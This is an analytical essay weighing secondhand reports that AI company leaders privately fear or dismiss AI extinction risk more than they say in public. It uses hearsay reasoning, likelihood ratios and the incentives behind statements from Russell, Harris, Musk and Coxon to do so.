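# How much weight secondhand reports of AI leaders' private risk views deserve

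## What is claimed, and how a report of it can be weighed

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google with its laboratory Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Their leaders talk fairly often in public about the dangers of AI. Several well-known people say that in private these leaders are more frightened, or more careless, than they let on. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Tristan Harris, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, have both told such stories. These are secondhand reports, meaning accounts of what a leader said or believes, given by someone else. In most of them, the original speaker is unnamed. In some, the remark passed through two or three people before reaching the public.

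How far to believe such a report depends on what it is a report of, and "they talk differently in private" covers at least three claims:

- (a) Leaders' private risk estimates are higher than their public ones. A risk estimate is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.
- (b) Leaders wish to stop, or at least to slow down, but feel unable to.
- (c) Leaders accept the risk, or do not mind it.

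How high a leader thinks the risk is, whether they say so honestly in public, and how they feel about it are separate questions. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and says so everywhere may still feel trapped in a race, while someone indifferent to extinction may have the lowest private estimate in the industry. An anecdote in which a chief executive wishes that everybody could stop is therefore evidence of that wish, and weak evidence that the executive minds the risk, but it doesn't show whether the estimate they give in public is honest.

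### What the leaders have said in public

When a leader's private views are said to differ from their public ones, anyone can check the public ones. The signers of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence from May 2023, agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority", and classed that risk with nuclear war and pandemics. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, all signed it. The New York Times, in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signers. According to the announcement *Statement on AI Extinction*, they included executives from Microsoft and Google but "notably not Meta". The organisers verified the signatures by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*,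 so this evidence doesn't depend on secondhand accounts. But the sentence gives no probability or time period, so people who put the risk at 1% or at 60% could sign it in good conscience.

Some leaders have estimated the probability of an AI disaster, known in the field's slang as "p(doom)". The term is ambiguous because "doom" may mean extinction, loss of control, or just something very bad. In February 2024, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Amodei saw a 10% to 25% chance that AI could destroy humanity. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) on stage in September 2025, he said he hated the term, then put a 25% chance on things going "really, really badly", as Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported. Neither estimate specified a time period, and the outcome in the later one is vaguer.

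Musk has given the same 10% to 20% range for different outcomes. At an investment summit in Riyadh in October 2024, he gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*. When Senator Ted Cruz asked him in 2025 how likely it was that killer robots would annihilate humanity, he answered "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent… in five to ten years", in the version printed in The Spectator's *Elon Musk's AI predictions should terrify us*. This second estimate is the only one from these leaders with both a definite outcome and a definite period.

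In June 2025, the podcaster Lex Fridman put the chance of AI destroying human civilisation at about 10% and asked Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company Alphabet, for his own number. Pichai gave none, so anyone who attributes a 10% estimate to him has taken it from Fridman. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Pichai calls the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but says he has faith in humanity to meet it, because people would unite against the danger if it really were high.

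On Pichai's view, the risk depends partly on what people do about it. Amodei (2026) agrees in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and rejects the picture of AI as a roll of dice with a fixed probability of disaster. This makes it hard to compare a private number with a public one. Suppose a leader thinks the risk is 10% if the industry slows down and 40% if it doesn't, and considers the two equally likely. The leader might say 25% on stage, then 40% at a dinner where the talk turns to what happens if nobody slows down. A guest who repeats the 40% is quoting the leader accurately, but that figure doesn't contradict the public one.

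The public warnings became much sharper in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in AI models' capabilities. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, quoted his most concrete worry, a catastrophe far short of extinction. Amodei warned that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and potentially do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

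The other leaders answered the same day. Within nine hours, Musk had written "Dario is right", Altman had agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", and Hassabis had called the essay's direction correct (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman explained that pacing did not mean stopping, but that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (ABC11, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). Eleven days later, he and Amodei were urging world leaders to cooperate on governing AI (Compton and Lachter, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*).

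By contrast, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, called the worries "made up" (Martindale, 2026, *AI leaders clash over safety fears*). Because leaders' public views differ this much, how much a private remark reveals depends on who made it. If Musk told a friend that AI has a one-in-five chance of wiping out humanity, the friend would learn nothing that viewers of the Cruz interview didn't already know, but the same remark from Huang would sharply contradict his public position. When a secondhand report names no speaker, its audience can't compare the remark with the speaker's public statements to see whether they differ.

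The other two claims also have public counterparts. In The Economist's recorded interview *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), Musk said of AI's progress that "even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't". He also said that if a stop button existed "we probably shouldn't press it", because the likeliest outcome is abundance. He told the same interviewer that AI can take him from "exhilaration to terror" in a single day, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. In July 2025, Axios reported, he said that even if AI turned out badly he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". A secondhand report that some leader feels powerless to stop AI's progress, or is oddly at peace with the danger, could be accurate and still add nothing to what one leader has said on camera.

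A private remark is best compared with public statements from the same period, because leaders' views can change. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that over the preceding few months he had become convinced of the need for pacing. If a private remark from 2024 differs from public statements made in late 2026, the difference may show only that the speaker changed their mind.

### How far one anecdote should move a listener

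Suppose the claim at issue is that leaders' private risk estimates are higher than their public ones, and an alarming anecdote turns up. The anecdote would obviously be likely if the claim were true. What a listener also needs to know is how likely it would be if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio puts the two together: it is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. To use it, write the starting belief as odds and multiply:

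new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an alarming anecdote has a 0.9 chance of surfacing if private views are darker than public ones, and a 0.6 chance if the two match. The anecdote is then 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 times as likely to surface if private views are darker. A listener who began at even odds, 1 to 1, moves to 1.5 to 1. The probability that private views are darker rises from 50% to only 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 60%.

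Several independent anecdotes are much stronger evidence than one. If each multiplies the odds by 1.5, five of them raise even odds to about 7.6 to 1, or 88%. Five retellings of one conversation still give only 60%, because once the first version is out, the other four are about equally likely to follow whether the claim is true or false. Each retelling therefore has a ratio of about 1 and adds almost nothing. Independent corroboration, meaning support from a source that doesn't derive from the same conversation or teller, thus matters more than the number of articles and podcasts that repeat a story. Two guests who heard the same remark at the same table are an intermediate case. They can check each other's hearing, but they can't show that the leader meant the remark or would have made it on another evening.

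An alarming story can have a probability as high as 0.6 even if leaders say the same things in private as in public, partly because their public statements are already alarming. The other reason is a selection effect. Guests who hear a chief executive say over dinner that things will probably turn out fine rarely repeat it, but they retell a frightening remark for years.

An example, again with invented numbers, shows how strong this filter can be. Suppose a leader has fifty private conversations about AI risk. Each has a 4.5% chance of producing an alarming remark that somebody repeats in public if the leader's private views are darker than the public ones, and a 1.8% chance if the two match. If someone picked one conversation in advance and it produced such a story, the story would favor the darker case by a ratio of 2.5. But the public learns only that at least one of the fifty conversations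 produced a story. The chance of that is about 90% in the darker case and 60% in the matching one, which lowers the ratio to 1.5. With two hundred conversations, the chances rise to over 99% and about 97%, and the ratio falls almost to 1, so a single anecdote is weaker evidence when the leader talks to more people.

The absence of a story is also evidence, though hardly anyone counts it. If a story has a 0.9 chance of surfacing when the claim is true and 0.6 when it is false, the chance of no story is 0.1 or 0.4 respectively. Hearing no story is therefore four times as likely if the claim is false, which lowers a 50% probability to 20%. Suppose the claim is about six leaders as a group, and there are independent anecdotes about five of them and none about the sixth. The five anecdotes alone raise the probability from 50% to 88%, but counting the silence about the sixth lowers it to about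 65%.

All of these figures depend on the 0.9 and the 0.6, which nobody has measured. A reader who thinks leaders are guarded in public and completely open among friends will replace the 0.6 with a lower number and get a higher ratio, but the arithmetic at least shows which estimates are in dispute.

### Why courts distrust hearsay

Courts have dealt with retold remarks for centuries, and common-law courts exclude them by default. Hearsay, roughly, is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof that its content is true. The usual explanation for the rule is that the speaker may have misperceived the event, misremembered it, lied about it, or described it in words that the listener misunderstood. A court can put a live witness under oath, watch the witness's face and let the other side ask questions, but it can't do any of this with a speaker who isn't there.

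A leader's remark about his own beliefs avoids some of these faults. He doesn't have to observe or remember an event to report how worried he is at that moment, and American courts admit many statements about a speaker's present state of mind partly for this reason. His sincerity and wording are still open to doubt, because he may have been joking or flattering a worried guest, and he may have reasons to shade his words in private as well as in public. The person who repeats the remark may then mishear it, misremember it, misrepresent it or word it unclearly, and so may each further person in the chain. Suppose each of three people has an 80% chance of passing on the sense intact, which is an invented figure but not a harsh one. The sense would then survive all three retellings about half the time.

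Reports can misrepresent a remark even when a recording exists. In the 2026 interview with The Economist, the interviewer brought up a 10 to 20% chance of killer robots wiping out humanity. Musk replied that there was still risk and that "It's not zero". When she asked again whether the figure still held, he talked about the heat death of the universe. Yet Fong's *Musk highlights existential threat amid headlong race for AI* presented the 10 to 20% as an assessment Musk had offered in the interview, and the summary printed above the transcript describes him as maintaining it. Pichai's answer to Fridman was also changed. In the version Axios quoted, the sentence begins with his optimism, followed by a "but" and the high risk. In the full exchange, the "but" comes after the risk and introduces his faith in humanity. A reader can find both changes in a few minutes by checking the transcripts,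 but a remark at a private dinner usually has no transcript.

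## Retold conversations and the people who retell them

Without a transcript, a listener can still ask who heard the remark, how many people passed it on, and what the teller gains if the audience believes it. Four well-known reports differ widely on these points. Stuart Russell says he spoke in person to the chief executive he cites, while the podcaster Steven Bartlett got his stories from friends. Elon Musk repeats an insult aimed at him, and Jacob Coxon describes what he heard from colleagues.

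### Russell's unnamed chief executive

Russell says that the head of a leading AI company told him the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. In Whitworth's December 2025 newspaper interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, Russell said the executive reasoned that the companies are in an arms race that none of them can leave on its own, and that governments could end it through regulation but won't until something terrible happens. The same month, in The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), Russell told Bartlett that the executive had already talked to governments and come away believing they wouldn't act.

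The executive was ranking a catastrophe above a later disaster in which humanity loses control of AI altogether, but "best case" in a headline can make it sound as though he hoped for the catastrophe. The remark is mostly relevant to the claim that leaders want to slow down and feel unable to. It also suggests that he takes the danger seriously, but it contains no risk estimate, and without his name nobody can tell whether he is more pessimistic in private than in public.

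Russell told the story again at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. He told it once more that summer on a podcast quoted by Gardels in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*. In every version, a single executive makes the comparison with Chernobyl, and his point is about regulation. Because Russell took part in the conversation, the chain of retelling (the people through whom a remark passed between the original speaker and the public) consists of him alone, which is about as good as an anonymous report gets. His consistency doesn't quite establish accuracy, though, because someone who tells a story often may end up remembering the story rather than the conversation. Russell also told Bartlett that he sees the same two possibilities as the executive, so some of the phrasing may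 be Russell's own.

In New Delhi he went further. He told NDTV that "pretty much all the leading CEOs" had admitted an enormous risk to humanity, that in private they say "I wish I could stop", and that only Dario Amodei had said so publicly. He said he had heard similar things in private from "the other CEOs". This is hard to reconcile with what he had said two months earlier, when he told Bartlett that he hadn't spoken to Sam Altman about the subject and told Whitworth that he hadn't talked to Musk for years. Unless he spoke to them over the winter, his private conversations didn't cover the heads of OpenAI or xAI. He was more careful when he spoke to the news agency AFP at a summit in the same city that month. He said he believed that each of the main chief executives "wants to disarm", in the version printed in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026).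 That is a reasonable inference from the pressures he describes, but he didn't claim to have heard each of them say it.

Russell has named the leader in one such conversation. In pre-trial testimony on 2 December 2025, he said that Demis Hassabis had voiced very similar concerns about being in "a race that they couldn't pull out of", as PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reported. This report is more useful than the Chernobyl story because Hassabis can deny it and anyone can compare it with what he says in public. But it gives no reason to attribute the Chernobyl remark to him, since Russell says many leaders feel trapped.

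The leaders' later calls for a slowdown partly support Russell's account. In the summer, he told the podcast that both Amodei and Hassabis had said they wanted to stop if everyone else did, and in September, Altman and Musk joined them in backing slower development. The leaders said these things themselves, so this is independent corroboration of a wish to slow down. It is weaker support for "I wish I could stop", since neither Altman nor Musk called for a stop. Amodei also said he had come to support pacing only recently, so the views leaders expressed in September may not be the ones they held in February. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who surely counts as a leading chief executive, dismisses the worries altogether. And the more closely leaders' public statements match their private ones, the less reason there is to think they are hiding anything.

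Russell's account of how the leaders feel has shifted as well. In December, he doubted that they "feel it in their gut". By summer, he thought they were "really quite terrified". AI had advanced a good deal in between, so the leaders' mood may have changed, but both times he was giving his own impression.

Other people's retellings also exaggerated the story. Madhyamam's *AI guru Stuart Russell warns of a Chernobyl-scale AI disaster without regulation* changed the one executive to "some executives". According to a summary published with the transcript of Bartlett's interview, chief executives privately acknowledge a 25–30% probability of extinction, but Russell cited the 25% as Amodei's estimate while listing things leaders had said on the record. Russell himself can be imprecise with numbers. In his testimony, he included Sundar Pichai among people whose estimates were in the same range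 as a 25% estimate, but Pichai had given no number when Lex Fridman asked him for one.

Russell is an interested narrator, someone who gains money, influence or support for a cause if people believe the story. He is president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and he campaigns for the kind of regulation that the executive supposedly wants. He was also an expert witness for Musk in the 2026 trial against OpenAI, paid $5,000 an hour, according to the Associated Press report *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (eWeek, 2026) described him as the only expert on AI technology that Musk's side called. He gave pre-trial testimony two days before the Bartlett episode appeared.

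OpenAI asked the court to exclude Russell as a "prominent AI doomer". The Midas Project, a civil society group, replied that Altman had signed the same extinction statement as Russell in 2023, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. OpenAI was attacking Russell's opinions, and nothing in the dispute suggests that he invented a conversation. He also volunteered that he had never raised the subject with Altman, which someone making up evidence for a cause would be unlikely to do. Advocacy is more likely to affect which conversations he repeats and how far he generalises from them, and the February version is weakest on that point.

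### Harris, Bartlett and the 20% gamble

A week before the Russell episode, Bartlett interviewed Tristan Harris in The Diary Of CEO's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes* (2025). Harris said that a co-founder of one of the most powerful AI companies, when asked to imagine a 20% chance that everybody dies and an 80% chance of utopia, answered that he would "clearly accelerate and go for the utopia". Bartlett said he had heard the same thing "almost verbatim" from a very successful friend, who was describing a conversation with the founder of "maybe the biggest AI company in the world". The founder's blasé attitude shocked Bartlett, and Harris said he had heard the same.

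The 20% figure came from the question, and the co-founder accepted it for the sake of argument. He may have thought the real risk was 2% or 50%. So the anecdote can't show that leaders' private risk estimates are higher than their public ones, though listeners could easily think it does. It bears on whether leaders accept the risk, but much depends on what he thought would happen if he didn't accelerate. If he was comparing the gamble with a safe world in which nobody builds the technology, most people would find his answer appalling. If he assumed that a rival would take the same gamble anyway, his answer is much weaker evidence of how he values other people's lives. Neither Harris nor Bartlett reports what alternative he had in mind.

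Bartlett and Harris tell the same story, but their accounts may not be independent. Bartlett's version came through his friend. Harris introduced his by saying that he and Bartlett both know people who have had private conversations, and later called it something he "had heard", so it is unclear whether the co-founder told him directly. If Harris also got it from a go-between, both versions may come from one conversation, and possibly from one friend.

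The close match between the two accounts makes it more likely that they describe the same conversation. Otherwise, two separate conversations must have produced the same odds, answer and casual tone. That could happen, because Musk's public estimates had made 20% a familiar number, and a founder who likes this answer may give it to everyone who asks. But copies of one story would also match, so the agreement that impressed Bartlett is poor evidence of a second source. He also gave his version just after hearing Harris's, which may have influenced his memory. The match would be stronger evidence if he had written down his friend's story beforehand.

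In the same conversation, Harris said that a friend of his had interviewed a lot of the top people at AI companies and summed up what they say when pressed. In the friend's account, they fall back on determinism, the inevitable replacement of biological life by digital life, and the idea that this would be good anyway. They feel they will die either way, so they would rather light the fire and see what happens. These are the friend's words, and they merge an unknown number of interviews into a single "they". One interviewee may have talked about digital life and another about dying either way, and perhaps nobody held all of these views. Bartlett said the summary gave him goosebumps and called it the perfect description of the private conversations, but a few minutes earlier he had said that what he knows of such conversations usually reaches him "one step removed".

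In Bartlett's remaining story, a billionaire friend told him that nobody should build this technology if there is even a 5% chance of the worst outcomes, and that some of the friend's own friends, who run AI companies, believe the chance is "much higher than that". The 5% is the billionaire's threshold, and nobody in the story gives an estimate. Even if every word is accurate, the private views could match what AI leaders have said in public, since Amodei's 25% and Musk's 10% to 20% are also much higher than 5%. Some leaders do talk in public about abundance and curing cancer, as Bartlett complained, but the same leader can give a frightening number in another interview.

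Neither teller seems to have lost anything by telling these stories. Harris wants the public to push back against the AI race, and the episode's title includes a call for protests. Bartlett makes his living from a podcast that benefits from startling conversations. They therefore had little reason to check a story before repeating it, though this doesn't suggest that either of them lied. Since they named nobody, no founder can correct them.

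### Musk, Page and the "speciesist" insult

Musk's story at least has a named speaker. He says Larry Page, the Google co-founder who was then its chief executive, called him a "specieist" (usually spelled "speciesist"), someone who favours humans over the digital life forms of the future. Musk repeated this under oath in April 2026. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk dated the exchange to 2015 and told the jury that OpenAI exists because of that insult.

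*The control key* (2023), an excerpt from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, gives a different date, placing the quarrel at Musk's 2013 birthday party in Napa Valley. According to Business Insider's *Larry Page accused Elon Musk of favoring human species* (2023), the New York Times put it at his 44th birthday celebration in 2015, also in Napa Valley, with several guests listening. The date matters because a quarrel in 2013 would help explain why Musk tried to keep Google from buying DeepMind, which Google did in 2014, while one in 2015 would have come just before he co-founded OpenAI. Both quarrels could have happened, since Isaacson writes that Musk raised the subject "almost obsessively" when he stayed at Page's house.

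Musk's own accounts of what followed also differ. He later called the insult "the last straw", but he told Isaacson that Page "refused to hang out with me anymore" because Musk had recruited Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's top AI scientists, for OpenAI. *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (Thier, 2023) reports that version, along with a 2023 television interview in which Musk traced OpenAI to his late-night talks with Page and his perception that Page didn't take safety seriously enough. Page's use of the insult is easier to believe than the claim that OpenAI exists because of it.

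The best evidence that Page used the word "speciesist" comes from another guest, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, who described the argument in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). By his account, Page defended digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution at a Napa Valley party in July 2015. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about, and Page at times accused him of being speciesist. Tegmark heard this himself and published it years before Musk launched xAI in 2023 or sued OpenAI in 2024. He isn't a neutral witness, because he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and received $10 million from Musk in 2015. Still, he wrote warmly about Page and had no stake in a lawsuit. Page has neither confirmed nor denied the remark in public.

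Musk, by contrast, had a large stake in the story by the time he testified. He was seeking more than $150 billion in damages, and it helped his case to show that he had founded OpenAI out of concern for humanity. The Jamaica Gleaner reported that the judge, speaking to the lawyers without the jury present, noted that Musk was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks. But his worry about Page predates the lawsuit. Ashlee Vance's 2015 biography, excerpted in Business Insider's *Elon Musk is terrified*, describes a dinner at which Musk said he was "really worried" that Page might build something destructive, even though he thought Page meant well. Musk therefore probably did not invent the disagreement for the trial.

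So the insult is quite well supported, but it doesn't suggest that Page was secretly afraid. Musk told CNBC that Page was "really not concerned about the danger of AI", according to Thier. The story comes closest to the claim that leaders don't mind the risk. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* reported Isaacson's version, in which Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans. That sounds like indifference to human extinction. Tegmark describes a more optimistic Page, who expected things to go well if people let digital minds be free. In both versions, Page argued his case in front of a crowd of party guests more than a decade ago, and he no longer runs Google.

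### Coxon's resignation

Only Coxon says outright that he has heard the same people talk one way to the press and another in private. When he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", and added, "I hear the same people express fear privately." His posts appear in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

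Coxon gave his own name and was reporting what he had heard himself. But he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, only the last four months at Anthropic, and he didn't say which company's executives he meant, when they spoke, or what they said. His wording also allows a fairly innocent reading, since an executive who calmly gives a 25% risk on stage and sounds frightened over lunch may have the same estimate in both places. Coxon's claim is about tone, so it is evidence of hidden risk estimates only if people who soften their language in public also lower the numbers they give.

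He gave up his equity by leaving Anthropic after four months, two months before it would have vested, as he told Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. This largely answers the suspicion that he was hyping AI to raise Anthropic's valuation, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. It is good evidence that he believes the danger is real, but weaker evidence that he described the executives accurately, because someone who is sincerely frightened can mistake other people's ordinary caution for fear. He also volunteered that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, which someone trying to damage the company would have left out.

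Colleagues backed Coxon within hours, under their own names. Besides Evan Hubinger's post, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected several others. Anna Wang of Anthropic, who used to work at Google DeepMind, called his view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Her colleague Drake Thomas wrote that he would give up his equity for a 1% higher chance of surviving, and that the fear wasn't marketing. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone.

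These posts are strong evidence that many researchers are afraid, because each writer is the best available source on their own fear. None of them repeats anything an executive said in private. Hubinger wrote "Jacob is correct here" above the post that mentioned executives, but he went on to talk about what "we" believe. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, came closest when he wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". That supports the idea that people near the top are worried, but it doesn't show that they hide it. Nobody has counted the colleagues who disagreed with Coxon and stayed quiet.

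The obvious objection is that Coxon offered no proof. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that he shared no emails, screenshots or specific examples. She quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said he wasn't blowing the whistle on either company. Their main complaint was that he gave regulators nothing to act on, but it also applies to the sentence about executives. Even the editors at Axios, who urged readers to take the warnings seriously, called them "impossible to validate or appraise".

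Coxon's defenders could say that he was describing a climate of opinion, which no single email would prove, and that publishing colleagues' private remarks would have betrayed their trust. Forlini allowed that his lack of detail might make it easier for others to speak up. His strongest defense is that he made the claim in front of people who could contradict him. Hundreds of current employees knew whether it matched their experience, and those who answered under their own names risked trouble with their employers. The Axios editors also wrote that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly spooked to them over several months, and those conversations don't derive from Coxon's posts. Amodei could have denied that his executives talk differently in private, but he instead said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to *I Agree With Jacob*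 (paddo, 2026), a post on a software developer's blog.

This reply gives good support to the claim that executives are afraid, but less to the claim that they conceal their fear. Amodei had been giving alarming numbers in public for years, so he could agree with most of what Coxon wrote without admitting that anyone at Anthropic softens their words for the press. To support the claim of concealment, Coxon would have needed to quote an executive's private remark, with a date, alongside something milder that the same person had told a reporter.

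## What leaders have reason to say, and what their conduct shows

Coxon did not have two contrasting quotations from the same executive, such as a frightened remark at lunch and a calm one to a reporter. Even those would show only that the executive had said two different things. An executive may want something from a lunch companion as well as from a reporter, so the private remark is not necessarily the sincere one, though most people who hear such stories assume it is.

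An executive who has dinner with Stuart Russell or Tristan Harris knows what worries them, and agreeing is easy and polite. Saying "I wish I could stop" also shifts responsibility onto rivals and governments. A researcher nervous about joining an AI company will probably prefer a boss who sounds nervous too, while the same executive may tell an investor that everything is under control. Each listener could honestly report what the executive "really thinks" and contradict the others.

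Leaders gain from sounding alarmed in public, partly because a dangerous product sounds like a powerful one. In September 2026, Sam Altman told Axios that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody", and in the same interview he promised "much, much, much more capable models" (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). OpenAI was about to release one called Astra. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic has found that its focus on safety helps it win business from big companies.

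Warnings can also win over lawmakers and recruits. Amy Goodman of Democracy Now! suggested that Altman's warnings to Congress had protected him because people saw him as a prophet. Her guest Karen Hao, who wrote a book about OpenAI, said Altman had made it a nonprofit because he couldn't compete with Google on capital. He could offer researchers a mission to make AI safe when he couldn't outbid Google for them.

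Leaders have at least as strong reasons to play the danger down. In December 2024, a freelance journalist wrote in The Obsolete Newsletter that they face pressure to do so from investors, lawyers, regulators and parent companies, and guessed that fear of regulation mattered most. The newsletter's best example is a secondhand story that names the people involved, from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. In it, Mark Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to get him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg reportedly feared that lawmakers would think companies like Facebook were going to do harm with AI.

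Altman's statements about AI risk became more optimistic as OpenAI grew. In February 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but in November 2023 he said "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct". The newsletter attributes such changes mainly to commercial and political pressure, though it allows that his views may have changed.

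By September 2026, Altman and Dario Amodei were both sounding more alarmed while their companies prepared to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that Anthropic's valuation could approach $2 trillion. Evidently, some leaders still voice alarm before a share sale. Concern about liability can also discourage or encourage warnings, since a warning gives a plaintiff's lawyer something to quote but makes it harder to accuse the company of hiding the danger.

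### Why private talk can be cheap

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker faces no penalty for its being false. If leaders gain by telling a guest that they are frightened, whether or not they are, they will all say it, and the guest will learn very little. Cheap talk is more informative when the speaker and listener want the same thing. For example, a chief executive has little reason to mislead a co-founder who asks about risk in order to plan the company's safety work.

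Leaders risk less by admitting fear in private than in public, but they also risk less by feigning it to please the listener. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of frightened leaders would admit their fear to Russell over dinner, and 60% of unworried ones would claim to be afraid too. The remark then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If 30% of frightened leaders would say the same thing to a reporter just before a share sale, but only 5% of unworried ones would, the ratio is 6. On these numbers, the public warning is much stronger evidence of fear than the private one.

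Private remarks deserve extra weight only when the speaker had little to gain from that listener. Coxon's warning cost him money, since he gave up equity when he resigned, but the executives he described lost nothing by sounding frightened in front of a colleague.

### Is the alarm just marketing?

Some critics go further and say that AI leaders talk about extinction to advertise their products, or to delay regulation by directing attention to a distant danger. If that were the whole explanation, leaders would be less frightened in private than in public. Most of the secondhand reports describe them as more frightened in private, so someone who believes both the critics and the reports has to explain why leaders would exaggerate the danger in public and then describe it as even worse in private.

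The Obsolete Newsletter replies that the leaders of most large technology firms don't talk this way, though they should if fear of extinction were good for business. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia has probably gained more than any other from the AI boom, compared the technology to a microwave oven. At the end of 2024, Musk was the only serving head of a big technology firm who said explicitly that AI threatened humanity's existence.

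This is a good answer to the claim that the whole industry is running a scare campaign, but it works less well for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose incentives differ from Microsoft's. An established company with many products has a lot to lose from frightened regulators, while a young laboratory has to persuade investors that its one technology will change the world. A commenter on the newsletter's post argued that Altman had used fear to build support for OpenAI and dropped it once it got in the way of profit. The newsletter's author largely agreed that this may have happened at least once, but guessed that Altman had believed what he said in 2015.

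An employee at one of the leading companies told the author that the founders' worry was "usually" genuine. The employee reported having discussed it with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings". This is another secondhand report from an unnamed source. It supports the view that the founders mean what they say, but it is not evidence that their private risk estimates are higher than their public ones.

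A sincere warning can also be good advertising. Altman may believe the next models are sobering and also be pleased that customers hear him say so. His commercial motive makes the warning weaker evidence that he is afraid, but it isn't evidence that he is calm.

### What conduct can reveal

Leaders' conduct alone does not show what they believe, because it reflects their beliefs, values and constraints together. This limits revealed preference, the inference from what people do to what they want or believe, even though actions are harder to fake than statements. A man who carries an umbrella may expect rain, or he may think rain unlikely but be wearing an expensive suit, or his wife may have handed it to him at the door. To infer his forecast from the umbrella, an observer must already know his values and circumstances. With AI leaders, the observer usually knows neither how much they care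 about the danger nor what alternatives they think they have.

### Bunkers

Altman himself described his survival supplies to the New Yorker in 2016, though they are often cited as a sign of secret fear. In the passage that SFist (2016) quoted, he discussed a lethal synthetic virus, an attack by AI and nuclear war, and mentioned guns, gold, gas masks, antibiotics, potassium iodide and land in Big Sur. Antibiotics and potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine, have no obvious use against a hostile AI. His plan to fly to Peter Thiel's house in New Zealand was for a pandemic.

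In October 2023, he was asked whether worry about AI had led him to prepare a bunker. He said he had "structures", but that none of it would help "if AGI goes wrong", Business Insider reported. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.) He later described the structures as reinforced underground concrete and said his reason was that people were "dropping bombs in the world again", according to The Washington Times (2026).

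In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI", and added that going in would be optional. The account is secondhand, since Hao got it from people who were present and published it in *Empire of AI* (2025). Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, report his reason was that governments would want the technology badly enough to put its makers in danger. So he was afraid of what other people might do to get AGI, and the story doesn't show that he expected AGI itself to kill anyone. He may also have announced the plan half in jest.

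Zuckerberg's shelter in Hawaii is much better documented. *Mark Zuckerberg insists the 5,000-square-foot underground structure* (Smith, 2024) summarised a Wired investigation that described what looked like a blast-resistant door, an escape hatch, and separate energy and food supplies. Zuckerberg called it "a little shelter" and "like a basement". The Washington Times reported that local planning documents mention a storm shelter and that the talk of a "postapocalyptic bunker" was speculation by unnamed sources.

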